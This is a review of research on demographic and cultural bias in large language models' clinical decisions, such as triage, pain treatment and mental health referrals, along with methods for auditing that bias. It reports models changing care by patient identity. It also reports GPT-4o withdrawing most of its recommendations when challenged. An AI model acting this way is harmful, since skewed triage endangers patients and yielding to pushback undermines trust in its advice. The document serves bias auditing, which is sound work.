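# Demographic and Cultural Bias in the Clinical Decisions of Large Language Models, and Attempts to Reduce It

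## What the models decide, and when a difference between patients is bias

Large language models (LLMs, or "models") are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer written prompts. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Doctors and patients now ask them medical questions, and researchers have been checking whether the answers depend on who the patient is. Here, a model is biased when a patient's race, sex, income, housing or language changes the care it recommends without a good reason, and the main difficulty is deciding what counts as a good reason.

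In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used the usual test. They built thousands of short written cases from the records of a Boston emergency department. Each case gave a made-up first name and the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, history and medications. It ended with a request for a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent). They then made a second copy of each case with the patient's sex changed and every clinical detail the same, so one version might describe "Keisha, 59-year-old female" and the other "Keisha, 59-year-old male".

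Suppose the complaint is chest pain, and the model puts the man at level 2 and the woman at level 3. Level 2 means the patient should not wait, and level 3 means the patient is stable enough to sit in the waiting room. If both are having a heart attack, the woman loses heart muscle while she waits. Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency, and undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are or, in a paired test, less urgent than the other version of the same patient.

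A nurse would also see how the patient looks, breathes and walks, which the written case leaves out. Young and Matthews say that they tested ratings of text, not triage itself.

### Where the answers reach patients

Besides urgency, a team at Mount Sinai in New York asked models about further tests, treatment and mental health assessment. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models how bad a patient's pain was and whether to give a strong opioid. Other researchers have studied diagnosis, hospital admission and invented cases for teaching medical students.

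Few doctors use AI for diagnosis so far. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covers all types of AI, 72% of US doctors said they used it for at least one task in their practice. The most common task was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a similar pattern at a European university hospital that built a model into its records system. Over five months, 1,028 people used it, mostly to find information and help with documentation. This is somewhat reassuring, but a doctor who reads a model's summary before meeting the patient still starts from the model's selection of what matters.

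Automated triage is further from routine use. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital and AI-assisted triage, a field much wider than language models. The AI tools were good at separating sicker patients from healthier ones, but the figures on equity were projected from assumptions rather than observed in patients. Ashour and El-Banna want such tools audited for each patient group before hospitals adopt them routinely.

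Members of the public often use chatbots without a doctor to check the answers. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. In the June survey behind Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 25% said they use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is a form of triage. In April 2026 Gallup reported that 14% of recent users, an estimated 14 million adults, had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of AI advice. One in five of the users in the KFF poll gave cost or poor access to care as a major reason for asking a chatbot, and the share was larger among people on lower incomes. So some of the people most exposed to unchecked answers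 belong to the groups of concern in bias studies.

### When identity should change the answer

Age should affect a model's decision in many cases. A 75-year-old with chest pain is more likely to be having a heart attack than a 25-year-old with the same pain, so a model that ignored age would make worse decisions. Sex matters too, since a young woman with abdominal pain might be pregnant. Young and Matthews left 22 of their 9,368 triage cases unpaired because swapping the patient's sex would have produced nonsense, such as a man with a complaint of pregnancy.

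Chest pain at 59 is less clear. Someone could defend the model that put Keisha at level 3 by pointing out that heart attacks are more common in men of that age. The defence answers the wrong question. Triage turns on whether a heart attack is likely enough that the patient can't safely wait, and for a 59-year-old with worrying chest pain it is, whatever their sex. For younger women the evidence even points the other way. Young and Matthews cite research in which women under 50 in hospital with a heart attack died at more than twice the rate of men their age. (Some of that gap may itself come from late or weak treatment.)

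Homelessness justifies different support, since a patient with nowhere to go may need a social worker, a safe discharge plan and somewhere to keep medicine. It doesn't make a fever less urgent. Yet in their pain audit, Young and Matthews describe an earlier study of emergency triage, grounded in patient outcomes, in which models did treat it as relevant to urgency. Mentioning homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use led the models to reorder patients in harmful ways, while mentioning race, language or insurance did not.

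Race itself seldom justifies a different triage level. A few conditions, such as sickle cell disease, differ in frequency by race, so race can reasonably affect how a disease ranks among the possible diagnoses. But once the chart includes the complaint, vital signs and history, race adds very little information about how long the patient can wait.

Treating everyone identically is therefore only one idea of fairness, and fitting treatment to need is another. The second requires knowing when to treat groups alike and when a real difference between them should count, which *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) calls difference awareness. The paper argues that fairness research has focused too heavily on identical treatment, but it also warns that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is discrimination. Current models do badly on tests of difference awareness. *Do LLMs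 Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests this may be because models replace the hard question of whether a difference matters in a given case with the easier one of whether both groups get the same answer.

There are signs of the same weakness in medicine. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025) told models to answer as if the models themselves were male or female. Their diagnoses stayed fairly consistent, but their judgments of whether the patient's gender was relevant varied more.

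### Three meanings of fairness

*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites a systematic review in which 91.7% of 24 studies found demographic bias in medical models. It is hard to know what to make of a count like that, because researchers measure different things and call all of them bias. Most of the measures come down to one of these:

- **The same answer for paired patients.** A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. The flip rate is the share of pairs that fail this test, and some of those failures are only the model's own randomness.
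- **Equal rates across groups.** The model rates the same share of each group as urgent.
- **Calibration.** A given score means the same real risk in every group.

A hypothetical model sorts emergency patients from two districts, one poorer and in worse health than the other. It uses the complaint, vital signs and history, but not the address.

| | Poorer district | Richer district |
|---|---|---|
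| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Seriously ill | 40 | 20 |
| Rated urgent | 60 | 20 |
| Seriously ill among the urgent | 36 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Rated non-urgent | 40 | 80 |
| Seriously ill among the non-urgent | 4 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

The model passes the paired test because changing the address on a chart never changes its answer. It is also calibrated, since in both districts patients rated urgent have a 60% chance of serious illness and those rated non-urgent have a 10% chance. But it fails the equal-rates test because it rates 60% of patients in the poorer district as urgent and only 20% in the richer one.

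Forcing the rates to match makes the ratings worse. Suppose the hospital requires 40 urgent ratings per district and chooses at random which patients to move. In the poorer district, 20 patients drop to non-urgent, and about 12 of them are seriously ill. In the richer district, 20 patients move up to urgent, and about 2 of them are seriously ill. A patient rated urgent now has a 60% chance of being seriously ill in the poorer district and a 35% chance in the richer one.

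The original table also shows a kind of unfairness, because the model's error rates differ between the districts. The model misses 4 of the 40 seriously ill patients in the poorer district (10%) and 8 of the 20 in the richer one (40%). It raises false alarms for 24 of the 60 patients who aren't seriously ill in the poorer district (40%) and 8 of the 80 in the richer one (10%). Some researchers want these error rates to be equal across groups, a standard called equalized odds. Alexandra Chouldechova proved that when groups differ in how often they are ill, a score can't be calibrated and also have equal error rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. Better engineering won't remove this conflict, so somebody has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept.

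The paired test can also conflict with calibration when the trait helps predict risk. Suppose there are equal numbers of older and younger patients with otherwise identical charts, and the illness is serious in 30% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones. A model that ignores age gives every patient a 20% risk. It passes the paired test but underestimates the risk for older patients and overestimates it for younger ones.

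Young and Matthews found the reverse in a real model, DeepSeek-V3.1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They ran it on 9,346 pairs of triage cases that differed only in the patient's sex and first name. Within each urgency level, the share of patients the hospital had actually admitted differed between women and men by at most 1.3 percentage points, within the limit of 3 they had set in advance. The share rated highly urgent differed by 2.4 points, also within its limit. But the model changed its answer on 12% of pairs, and in those it rated the woman less urgent about twice as often as the man (2.15 to 1). Per 1,000 pairs, the woman was rated less urgent in roughly 82 and the man in roughly 38. The net shift is too small to move a group average much, so an auditor who looked only at group averages would have approved the model.

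Calibration also depends on the outcome used to check it. Young and Matthews used hospital admission, which doctors decide. If doctors admit women less readily than equally sick men, a model that repeats the pattern will look well calibrated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) describes a similar problem with an older kind of algorithm, a care management system that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted costs, which are a poor measure of how ill someone is.

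The paired test seems the best of these measures for race in triage, where a patient's race should hardly ever matter. If used for age, it would often penalize a model for correctly taking age into account.

### What models may have learned from human care

Doctors also treat clinically similar patients differently. In the United States, patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less pain treatment than White patients, and Young and Matthews cite a meta-analysis covering twenty years of evidence across settings and types of pain. False beliefs partly explain the difference. In one sample of White medical students and residents, half believed false claims about how Black and White bodies differ. Those trainees judged a Black patient to be in less pain and chose less accurate treatment.

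The evidence on sex is less consistent. In one emergency department study, women and men reported similar pain, but 45% of the women received an opioid compared with 56% of the men, and the women waited longer. In a study with simulated back-pain patients, only the female clinicians were more willing to suggest antidepressants and mental health referral for women than for men.

A model learns from text that this same system produced, so training text is the most obvious possible source of bias. The best evidence for this comes from old models. Researchers who gave pain cases to GPT-2 and GPT-3 found that treatment differed across combinations of race and gender. Developers had not yet trained those models on human feedback, so the text alone must have been enough to produce the differences. Current models may not do the same. When a different team later tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real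 pain cases, race and sex made no difference.

In feedback training, people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model toward the answers that people prefer. The raters' own assumptions could enter the model this way. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports sex biases that are stable within a model but differ between models. Since developers draw on much of the same public text, this weakly suggests that the differences come from choices each company makes. Feedback training may also hide bias. Models learn to be careful when a prompt states a patient's race, but Young and Matthews point out that a less direct cue, such as a first name, might not trigger the same care.

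Bias may also come from gaps in the training data. If the data include few accounts of a disease in some group of patients, the model's output may reflect little besides the stereotype. For example, when GPT-4 wrote fictional patient cases, it exaggerated the differences between groups in how common diseases are.

Simple copying can't fully explain these results, though. In human heart care, the gap in deaths between women and men is widest among the young. In the triage cases, Google's Gemini-3-Flash did not favor men over women under 45, but among patients over 65 it gave the woman lower priority about twice as often as the man. Young and Matthews suspect, but did not test, that the model leans toward harmless explanations for an older woman's symptoms.

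### Demographic bias and cultural bias

Everything so far concerns demographic bias, in which a model gives two patients in the same health system different answers because of who they are. Cultural bias occurs when a model applies one society's medical practices and customs to patients everywhere. Societies differ in which drugs pharmacies stock, who pays, whether the family expects to hear the diagnosis before the patient does, and what words people use for distress. They also differ in how they triage patients, and Korean hospitals use their own triage scale.

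A model with this fault can pass every paired test. It may give a man and a woman in Lagos the same advice, which suits neither of them because it assumes an American insurer and clinic. Someone who knows local medical practice has to judge each answer on its own to catch this. The likely cause is again uneven coverage in the training text, which favours some languages over others.

Demographic and cultural bias can overlap. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models for differences by sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. Qwen, made by Alibaba, suggested less need for pain medication in women, a pattern also familiar in the United States. It also suggested transferring uninsured patients more often. Whether a transfer means better or worse care depends on how Chinese hospitals and insurance work, so a reader who assumes the American system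 could easily misjudge this result.

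## How a paired-vignette test is built and read

Most studies of demographic bias in medical models use the paired test because it needs no patient outcomes and costs little to run. Its results are harder to interpret because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A difference between the paired answers may therefore have nothing to do with the patient's demographics.

### From the case to the prompt

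The researcher first needs clinical cases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, the study of Chinese models, used 19 published cases with complaints such as headache, cough and sore throat, which have little to do with a patient's ethnicity or income. The cases should not all be clear-cut, because a patient in cardiac arrest needs help immediately whoever they are, and a test made up of such cases would find no bias in any model. For *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote clear, intermediate and borderline cases for each of four kinds of decision.

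Clinicians who don't know which identity the model will see should then check that the facts are consistent and set out the range of answers a competent doctor might give. Without that range, nobody can tell whether the model switched between two acceptable choices or switched to a dangerous one. This review is often inadequate. Bellibatlu and colleagues had one geriatrician review four draft ranges, two of them outside her specialty, and they don't count this as validation. No clinician reviewed the six cases that Young and Matthews prepared for their pain audit, though they also used 50 that a clinician had written.

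It also helps to write down in advance which differences in care would be medically justified. Bellibatlu and colleagues specified that they would accept earlier follow-up and more referrals for patients with limited English, but not later follow-up or fewer referrals. They accepted no difference in pain relief or urgency because of insurance.

The researcher then holds the clinical facts constant and changes one descriptor, but it is hard to change nothing else. In an early design, Bellibatlu and colleagues added "with limited English proficiency" to some prompts and nothing to the others, so the prompts differed in length as well as meaning. They fixed this by giving every patient a language level, either "full English" or "limited English". Some mismatches can't be fixed, such as the difference in word count between "Native American" and "Black".

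Small changes in wording can affect a model's answers as much as changes to the patient's identity. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they kept the patient the same and reworded one sentence per question, the model changed its answer on 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. An auditor who ran only the gender swap would have reported that the model was very sensitive to gender.

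Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a paraphrase control that changes about as much text as the swap does. When they applied it to an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. Bellibatlu and colleagues use other controls, such as an irrelevant detail (eye color) and an invented nationality. They would count only the part of a demographic difference that exceeds the largest change any control produces.

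### The comparison patient

A researcher can compare a case that states the patient's identity with the same case with identity left out, or with a version that uses a reference identity, usually a White man. The two comparisons can give quite different impressions of the same model.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to rate the urgency of children's emergency cases, first with no identity given, as a control, and then with one line added about the patient. Adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed the answer of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in 19% of cases, and adding "White" changed it in 16%. With the Black label, the model rated 10.5% of cases less urgent and 8.5% more urgent, while with the White label the figures were 8.8% and 7.1%. The net shift was about 2 percentage points toward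 less urgency with either label. Most of the 19% seems to come from adding a line about race, whichever race it names.

Compared with the same control, adding "stable housing" led Qwen2.5-7B to lower the urgency of 18% of cases and raise it in fewer than 1%. Adding homelessness led it to raise the urgency of 16% and lower it in 3%. If the researchers had compared homeless children only with housed ones as the reference, they would have seen a wide gap without knowing that more than half of it came from the model lowering the urgency of the housed children's cases.

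Still, a case with no demographic details is an imperfect neutral baseline. Its prompt is shorter, and because real charts nearly always give age and sex, the model may answer as if for a typical patient.

Comparing each group with a reference identity tests whether, for example, a Black woman gets the same care as a White man with the same symptoms, which is usually what people care about. Both prompts include a demographic label, so the effect of adding one largely cancels out. But the reference patient's care isn't necessarily correct. If a model gives White men too many opioids, a lower rate for everyone else may be better medicine. The other groups also share one set of reference answers, so a few odd ones can shift every group's measured difference in the same direction. Running both comparisons requires only one extra condition, and I'd want a good reason for leaving either out.

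### How often a model disagrees with itself

A language model writes by drawing each word from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely word. At ordinary settings, running the same prompt again can produce a different decision. Bellibatlu and colleagues twice gave a model an identical prompt describing a patient with a raised blood marker of heart damage and an abnormal heart trace. The model recommended intensive care in only one of the two runs.

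They call the rate of such changes the instability floor. To measure it, they ran each of sixteen invented cases ten times, unchanged, through a sequence of triage, tests, reassessment, prescribing and documentation. They scored six yes-or-no decisions in each run and compared every run with every other run of the same case. The decisions of their main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

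The floor varied widely by decision. It was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care, 14.2% for admission and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The last figure may partly reflect a vague question, since the prompt gave no criteria for caution. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the model gave the same answer all ten times, so the other 21 produced the whole floor. The figures for single decisions are rough because there were only sixteen cases.

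Five other models took the same test, one of them with six runs per case instead of ten.

| Model | Floor at default settings | Floor at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 2.7% |

Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini are nearly the same size but are at opposite ends of the table, so an auditor can't use one model's floor for another of similar size. Aljohani and colleagues checked stability before their audit and dropped one model that gave the same answer in all five runs on fewer than 4% of cases.

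When Bellibatlu and colleagues took the majority answer from five runs of their main model, the floor fell from 8.7% to 5.3%, a 39% reduction (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%). Majority voting does little for cases where the model gives each of two answers about half the time.

As the table shows, temperature 0 worked better on the researchers' own computer. On a commercial server, another model still gave inconsistent answers in about 2% of comparisons at temperature 0, down from 10% at temperature 1. A likely reason, according to earlier research, is that a server processes many users' requests together, and the mix can slightly alter the arithmetic.

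A hospital that runs its model at an ordinary temperature shouldn't rely on an audit at temperature 0. Suppose a descriptor raises a patient's chance of admission from 49% to 51%, which in ordinary use means two more admissions per hundred patients. At temperature 0, if the model takes the more likely decision, it always admits the patient with the descriptor and never admits the same patient without it. A rise from 60% to 90% wouldn't show up, because the model would admit the patient either way. Bellibatlu and colleagues advise testing at the settings the hospital will use, and mixing the conditions in random order in case a hosted model changes during the test.

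### What a flip rate can and can't reveal

Suppose a model admits patient A with probability *p* and patient B, who differs only in identity, with probability *q*. If the runs are independent, the answers differ when the model admits A and not B, or B and not A:

flip rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

The floor for each patient is the chance that two runs of the same prompt differ, which is 2*p*(1 − *p*) for A and 2*q*(1 − *q*) for B. The average of the two floors is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*², so:

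**flip rate = average floor + (*p* − *q*)²**

*Instability Floors* shows, as its main theoretical result, that the expected flip rate exceeds the average of the two floors by the square of the difference in admission probabilities. Auditors can therefore miss a serious difference because it barely raises the flip rate. Suppose the chance of admission is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. The floors are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49, and the expected flip rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50. Ten extra admissions per hundred patients is a serious difference, but it adds only 0.01 to the flip rate.

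A high flip rate does not prove bias. If both patients had a 50% chance of admission, half the pairs would flip without any bias. Even when a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, changes in wording can still change its answers. In the triage audit by Aljohani and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers across five repeat runs, yet adding a line of context changed its rating about 41% of the time, 20.4% toward more urgency and 20.3% toward less. Some of the added lines, such as arrival by ambulance, could reasonably affect the rating. The even split fits a general sensitivity to added text better than prejudice against one group, although opposite biases for different descriptors could also produce it.

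A flip rate equal to the floor does not prove that a model is fair either. In the admission example, an auditor who measured only A's floor would find 50%, the same as the flip rate, and might conclude that the model is fair. If the chances of admission were 0.6 and 0.7 instead, the flip rate would be 46%, below A's floor of 48%. Measuring both floors avoids this error, but the difference between the flip rate and the average floor is still very small. Even an auditor who knew the average floor exactly would need roughly 10,000 pairs to distinguish a flip rate of 50% from one of 49%.

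### Testing the direction

The same ten-point effect is much easier to see if the auditor records which patient was admitted when the two decisions differ. Suppose that in each of 200 pairs, the model has a 50% chance of admitting A and a 60% chance of admitting B. On average, the decisions will differ in 100 pairs, with only B admitted in 60 and only A in 40. The signed difference is 20 admissions out of 200 pairs, or ten percentage points.

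McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be if identity made no difference. Each changed pair would then be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A hundred fair tosses split 60 to 40 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 5.7% of the time. That is just above the usual 5% threshold, so the result is only suggestive. With twice as many pairs and the same proportions, 120 to 80, the probability falls to about 0.6%. A 50 to 50 split would have given the same flip rate but no evidence of a direction.

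Unlike these cases, many real ones have an obvious answer, and the decision hardly ever flips. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a ten-point shift using the mix of stable and contested decisions they had observed. With one run per patient, the signed test detected the shift 15% of the time with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. A null result from a few dozen single-run cases is therefore weak evidence against an effect of this size.

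Signed tests also miss effects that cancel out. When the simulated shift went up in half the cases and down in the other half, the test detected it only about 5% of the time, even with 300 cases. A model that undertreated women with chest pain and overtreated women with abdominal pain could pass for the same reason. To catch this, a researcher can test each complaint separately, or run every case many times for both patients and estimate the effect in each case.

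A researcher who has access to the model's probabilities can avoid some of the noise. Yang and colleagues point out that the flip rate misses a fall from 95% to 85% in the probability of "yes", because "yes" is still the most likely answer. In their experiments, measures that compared the probabilities directly were far more sensitive than the flip rate. Those measures give the size of a change but not its direction, so Yang and colleagues used a regression to find the direction.

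### Counting the tests and the cases

An audit that compares many groups on many decisions will find some differences by chance. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Holm's correction limits this risk by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If a study compares seven identities with a White man and the smallest p-value is 0.01, the corrected value is 0.07, which is no longer significant.

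In large exploratory studies, researchers often control the false discovery rate instead, which limits the expected share of false findings among their reported results. Some correction is essential at that scale. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their pain audit, so they could expect up to about 69 p-values below 0.05 by chance alone.

Repeat runs can also make a study look larger than it is. The study of Chinese models ran every prompt 25 times and collected 45,600 responses about diagnosis and treatment, but they concern only 19 cases. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls it pseudoreplication to treat each response as if it came from a separate participant. The answers to one case resemble each other, so the hundredth run of that case adds much less information than a new case would.

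*GYROval* (2026) applies a standard formula from survey research to language models to estimate how much information is lost when results from the same case are correlated. With *n* runs per case and a correlation of *ρ* between those results, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1). If an audit runs each of 10 cases 100 times and the correlation is 0.5, the factor is 50.5, so the 1,000 results carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

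The remedy is to average the runs within each case and then analyze the averages. This can show that a study was too small to find anything. With six cases there are only 64 ways to assign plus and minus signs to the case averages, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. Young and Matthews note that none of their six-case comparisons could have survived correction for seven identities.

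There is no agreed minimum number of cases. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters (here, cases) as the usual minimum for one common statistical correction, and warns that with 11 to 20, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. *A validity-guided workflow* rejects any single cutoff because the number needed depends on the data and the method. The same reasoning applies to models, so a researcher who tests five LLMs to draw a conclusion about LLMs in general has a sample of five.

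### Showing that a difference is small

A non-significant result can mean that the groups get the same care or that the study was too small to detect a difference. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, uses an equivalence test to distinguish the two. The researcher chooses in advance the largest difference that would be harmless, then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the true difference is within that margin in either direction. This usually means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval falls within the margin.

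Suppose two audits each find a one-percentage-point difference in admission rates, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5 points in the first and from −7 to 9 in the second. Neither difference is significant. If the equivalence margin is three points, the first result supports equivalence because its whole interval falls within the margin, but the second interval is too wide to support much of a conclusion. Choosing the margin is a clinical judgment. Young and Matthews allowed one point on a ten-point pain scale, which they acknowledge is generous, so they also reported tighter margins.

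Some summary measures show a difference between groups where none exists. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined two of these, the average absolute gap between groups and the gap between the highest and lowest group. Random errors above and below zero cancel in a signed average, but taking absolute values makes every error count as a gap.

Sampling noise alone can produce large gaps between groups. Suppose a model's true admission rate is 20% for every group, and it is tested on 100 different patients per group. The average absolute gap between two groups will be about 4.5 percentage points. With ten groups, the gap between the highest and lowest will average about 12 points. Smaller groups increase the noise, which is a particular problem for audits that divide patients by race, sex and income at once. Lum and colleagues offer a correction that subtracts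 the expected noise from the variation between groups. On a real income dataset, the uncorrected measures showed significant disparities that were no longer significant after correction.

Rerunning an unchanged prompt gives a rough check on the same problem. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), the average absolute difference between two identical runs of a triage experiment was 1.1 percentage points, while the influences under study shifted the choices by an average of 15 points.

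## Vignettes that state who the patient is

The simplest way to run a paired test is to write the patient's identity into the case. The best-known such study, published by a Mount Sinai team in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, found bias in all nine models it tested. Other teams using similar methods have found differences in the opposite direction or almost no difference.

### The Mount Sinai emergency study

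The nine models judged 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions, and gave more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare* reports that half of the cases came from real patients and half were synthetic. One version of each case left out the patient's identity, as a control, and the other 31 each described the patient differently, for example by race, income, housing or sexual orientation. The models decided how urgent the case was, what further tests to order, how to treat the patient and whether a mental health assessment was needed.

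Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) relays the main results from the paper's abstract. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and often recommended only basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients. These differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

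With 1.7 million answers, though, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The study's preprint, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), reports the size of the differences for each decision, although it covers only 500 synthetic cases and 23 descriptors. It gives each model a bias score for each decision, which is the average gap between the described patients and the control, regardless of direction.

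| Decision | Lowest bias score | Highest bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2.3% (GPT-4o) |
| Further tests | 0.3% (Gemma 2 9B) | 1.2% (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2 72B) |
| Treatment | 1.0% (Gemma 2 27B) | 2.4% (Phi-3.5 Mini) |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2% (Gemma 2 9B) | 25.0% (Qwen2 72B) |

The score ignores direction, so random variation raises it, and the preprint's analysis did not control for variation between runs. Suppose a model changes its answer to a yes/no question on 9% of reruns, which is close to the instability floor of Claude Haiku 4.5. With 500 cases, noise alone would then produce an average gap of about one percentage point, so it could account for much of the urgency row.

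Pooling the nine models' results and keeping the direction of each difference shows that the models were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to call a patient urgent if the patient was Black, homeless, Native American or transgender (p = 0.02). These differences are the opposite of undertriage, and they would not be significant after a strict correction for 23 groups, though the published study had twice as many cases.

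Some individual models showed larger effects on tests and treatment. On a four-step scale from no tests to advanced imaging, Qwen2 72B placed high-income patients 0.22 steps above the control, equivalent to moving 22 of every 100 patients up one step. Phi-3.5 Mini placed homeless patients 0.23 steps higher on a scale from outpatient care to intensive care.

The effects on mental health assessment were much larger. On the yes/no question of whether to recommend one, GPT-4o's average score was 0.84 higher for homeless patients than for the control, which seems to mean about 84 more recommendations per hundred patients. Qwen2 72B's score was 0.53 higher for bisexual patients. In one case, a 45-year-old had back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment once the case described the patient as gay, bisexual or transgender, although two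 physicians saw no reason for one.

The word "heterosexual" had the same effect in that case and in four of the five examples that Omar and colleagues print. Doctors rarely note a patient's sexual orientation in a back pain case, so a model may treat any mention of it as relevant. This can't be the whole explanation, because LGBTQIA+ patients still got the recommendation about 32% more often than heterosexual patients.

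According to the study's abstract, models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. This is the study's most quoted result, but Tzortzatou Nanopoulou describes the comparison as being with "other groups", which would be a much stronger claim about bias. Suppose physicians think 10% of patients need an assessment, and a model recommends one for 30% of control patients and 65% of gay patients. The model recommends assessments for gay patients 6.5 times as often as physicians would, but only 2.2 times as often as it does for control patients. The rest of the excess comes from recommending too many assessments for all patients.

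Omar and colleagues also challenged GPT-4o on 40 of these recommendations. In 30 of them, the model justified its advice by the patient's identity, often on the grounds that such groups have more mental health problems, and it withdrew 20 of the 30 when challenged. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* gives 67% as the share of cases in which prompting reduced bias. That reading is generous, because a model that readily withdraws advice when challenged would also withdraw good advice. A fair test would challenge some sound recommendations too.

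### Mental health referrals can rise or fall

Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, ran a similar test on 100 clinic cases, which OpenAI's o1 model wrote and two senior gastroenterologists reviewed. Ten models answered four questions about each case, in a control version and with 33 patient descriptors. Mental health referrals again differed often and by large amounts. The odds of a referral were 1.63 times the control's for Black homeless patients (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.99), 1.50 times for Black transgender women and 1.49 times for low-income patients.

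The effect of an odds ratio on patients depends on the starting rate. A ratio of 1.63 would raise the referral rate to 41% if the models refer 30% of control patients, but to only 8% if they refer 5%.

The effect was reversed for dizziness. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 100 synthetic emergency cases, again with a control and 33 descriptors. They ran every prompt ten times and collected just over two million answers. Compared with the control, mental health referrals fell by 7.7 percentage points for homeless patients (5.9 to 9.5), by 9.1 for Black homeless patients and by 12.2 for Black transgender women (10.3 to 14.0). The differences were largest when the diagnosis was unclear.

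The effect of income also reversed between the two studies. In the dizziness study, a low-income descriptor raised recommendations for brain imaging by 4.0 points, whereas in the emergency study, high-income patients got more scans.

Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang worked on all three studies, and the dizziness and gastroenterology tests have almost the same design, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the reversal. One possible reason is a difference in starting rates. Anxiety is a common cause of dizziness, so the models may already refer many control patients, which leaves room for the rate to fall. A descriptor such as "homeless" might then make the models favor physical causes. In the back pain case, physicians saw no reason for an assessment, so the rate could only rise. This is a guess that neither study tested.

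The dizziness study also doesn't show which patients got better care, because it measured changes from the control rather than from a correct answer. An unnecessary referral can stigmatize a patient and distract from a physical illness, while a missed one can leave a patient without help. If the models refer too many dizzy patients in general, the 12-point fall brought Black transgender women closer to good care.

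### Triage of children

Aljohani and colleagues used 352 real visits to a children's emergency department. They told the models to ignore race, language, insurance, housing and similar details, so a model that followed this instruction would have given the same rating with or without them.

Every model changed some of its ratings when the researchers added a line about race or language, but the share varied widely. MedLLaMA2-7B kept its rating 89% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 81% and GPT-OSS-120B 47%. MedGemma-27B-Text, which Google built for medicine, kept its rating only 28% of the time, and 55% of its ratings moved by more than one ESI level. Larger models and models trained for medicine were not reliably more consistent.

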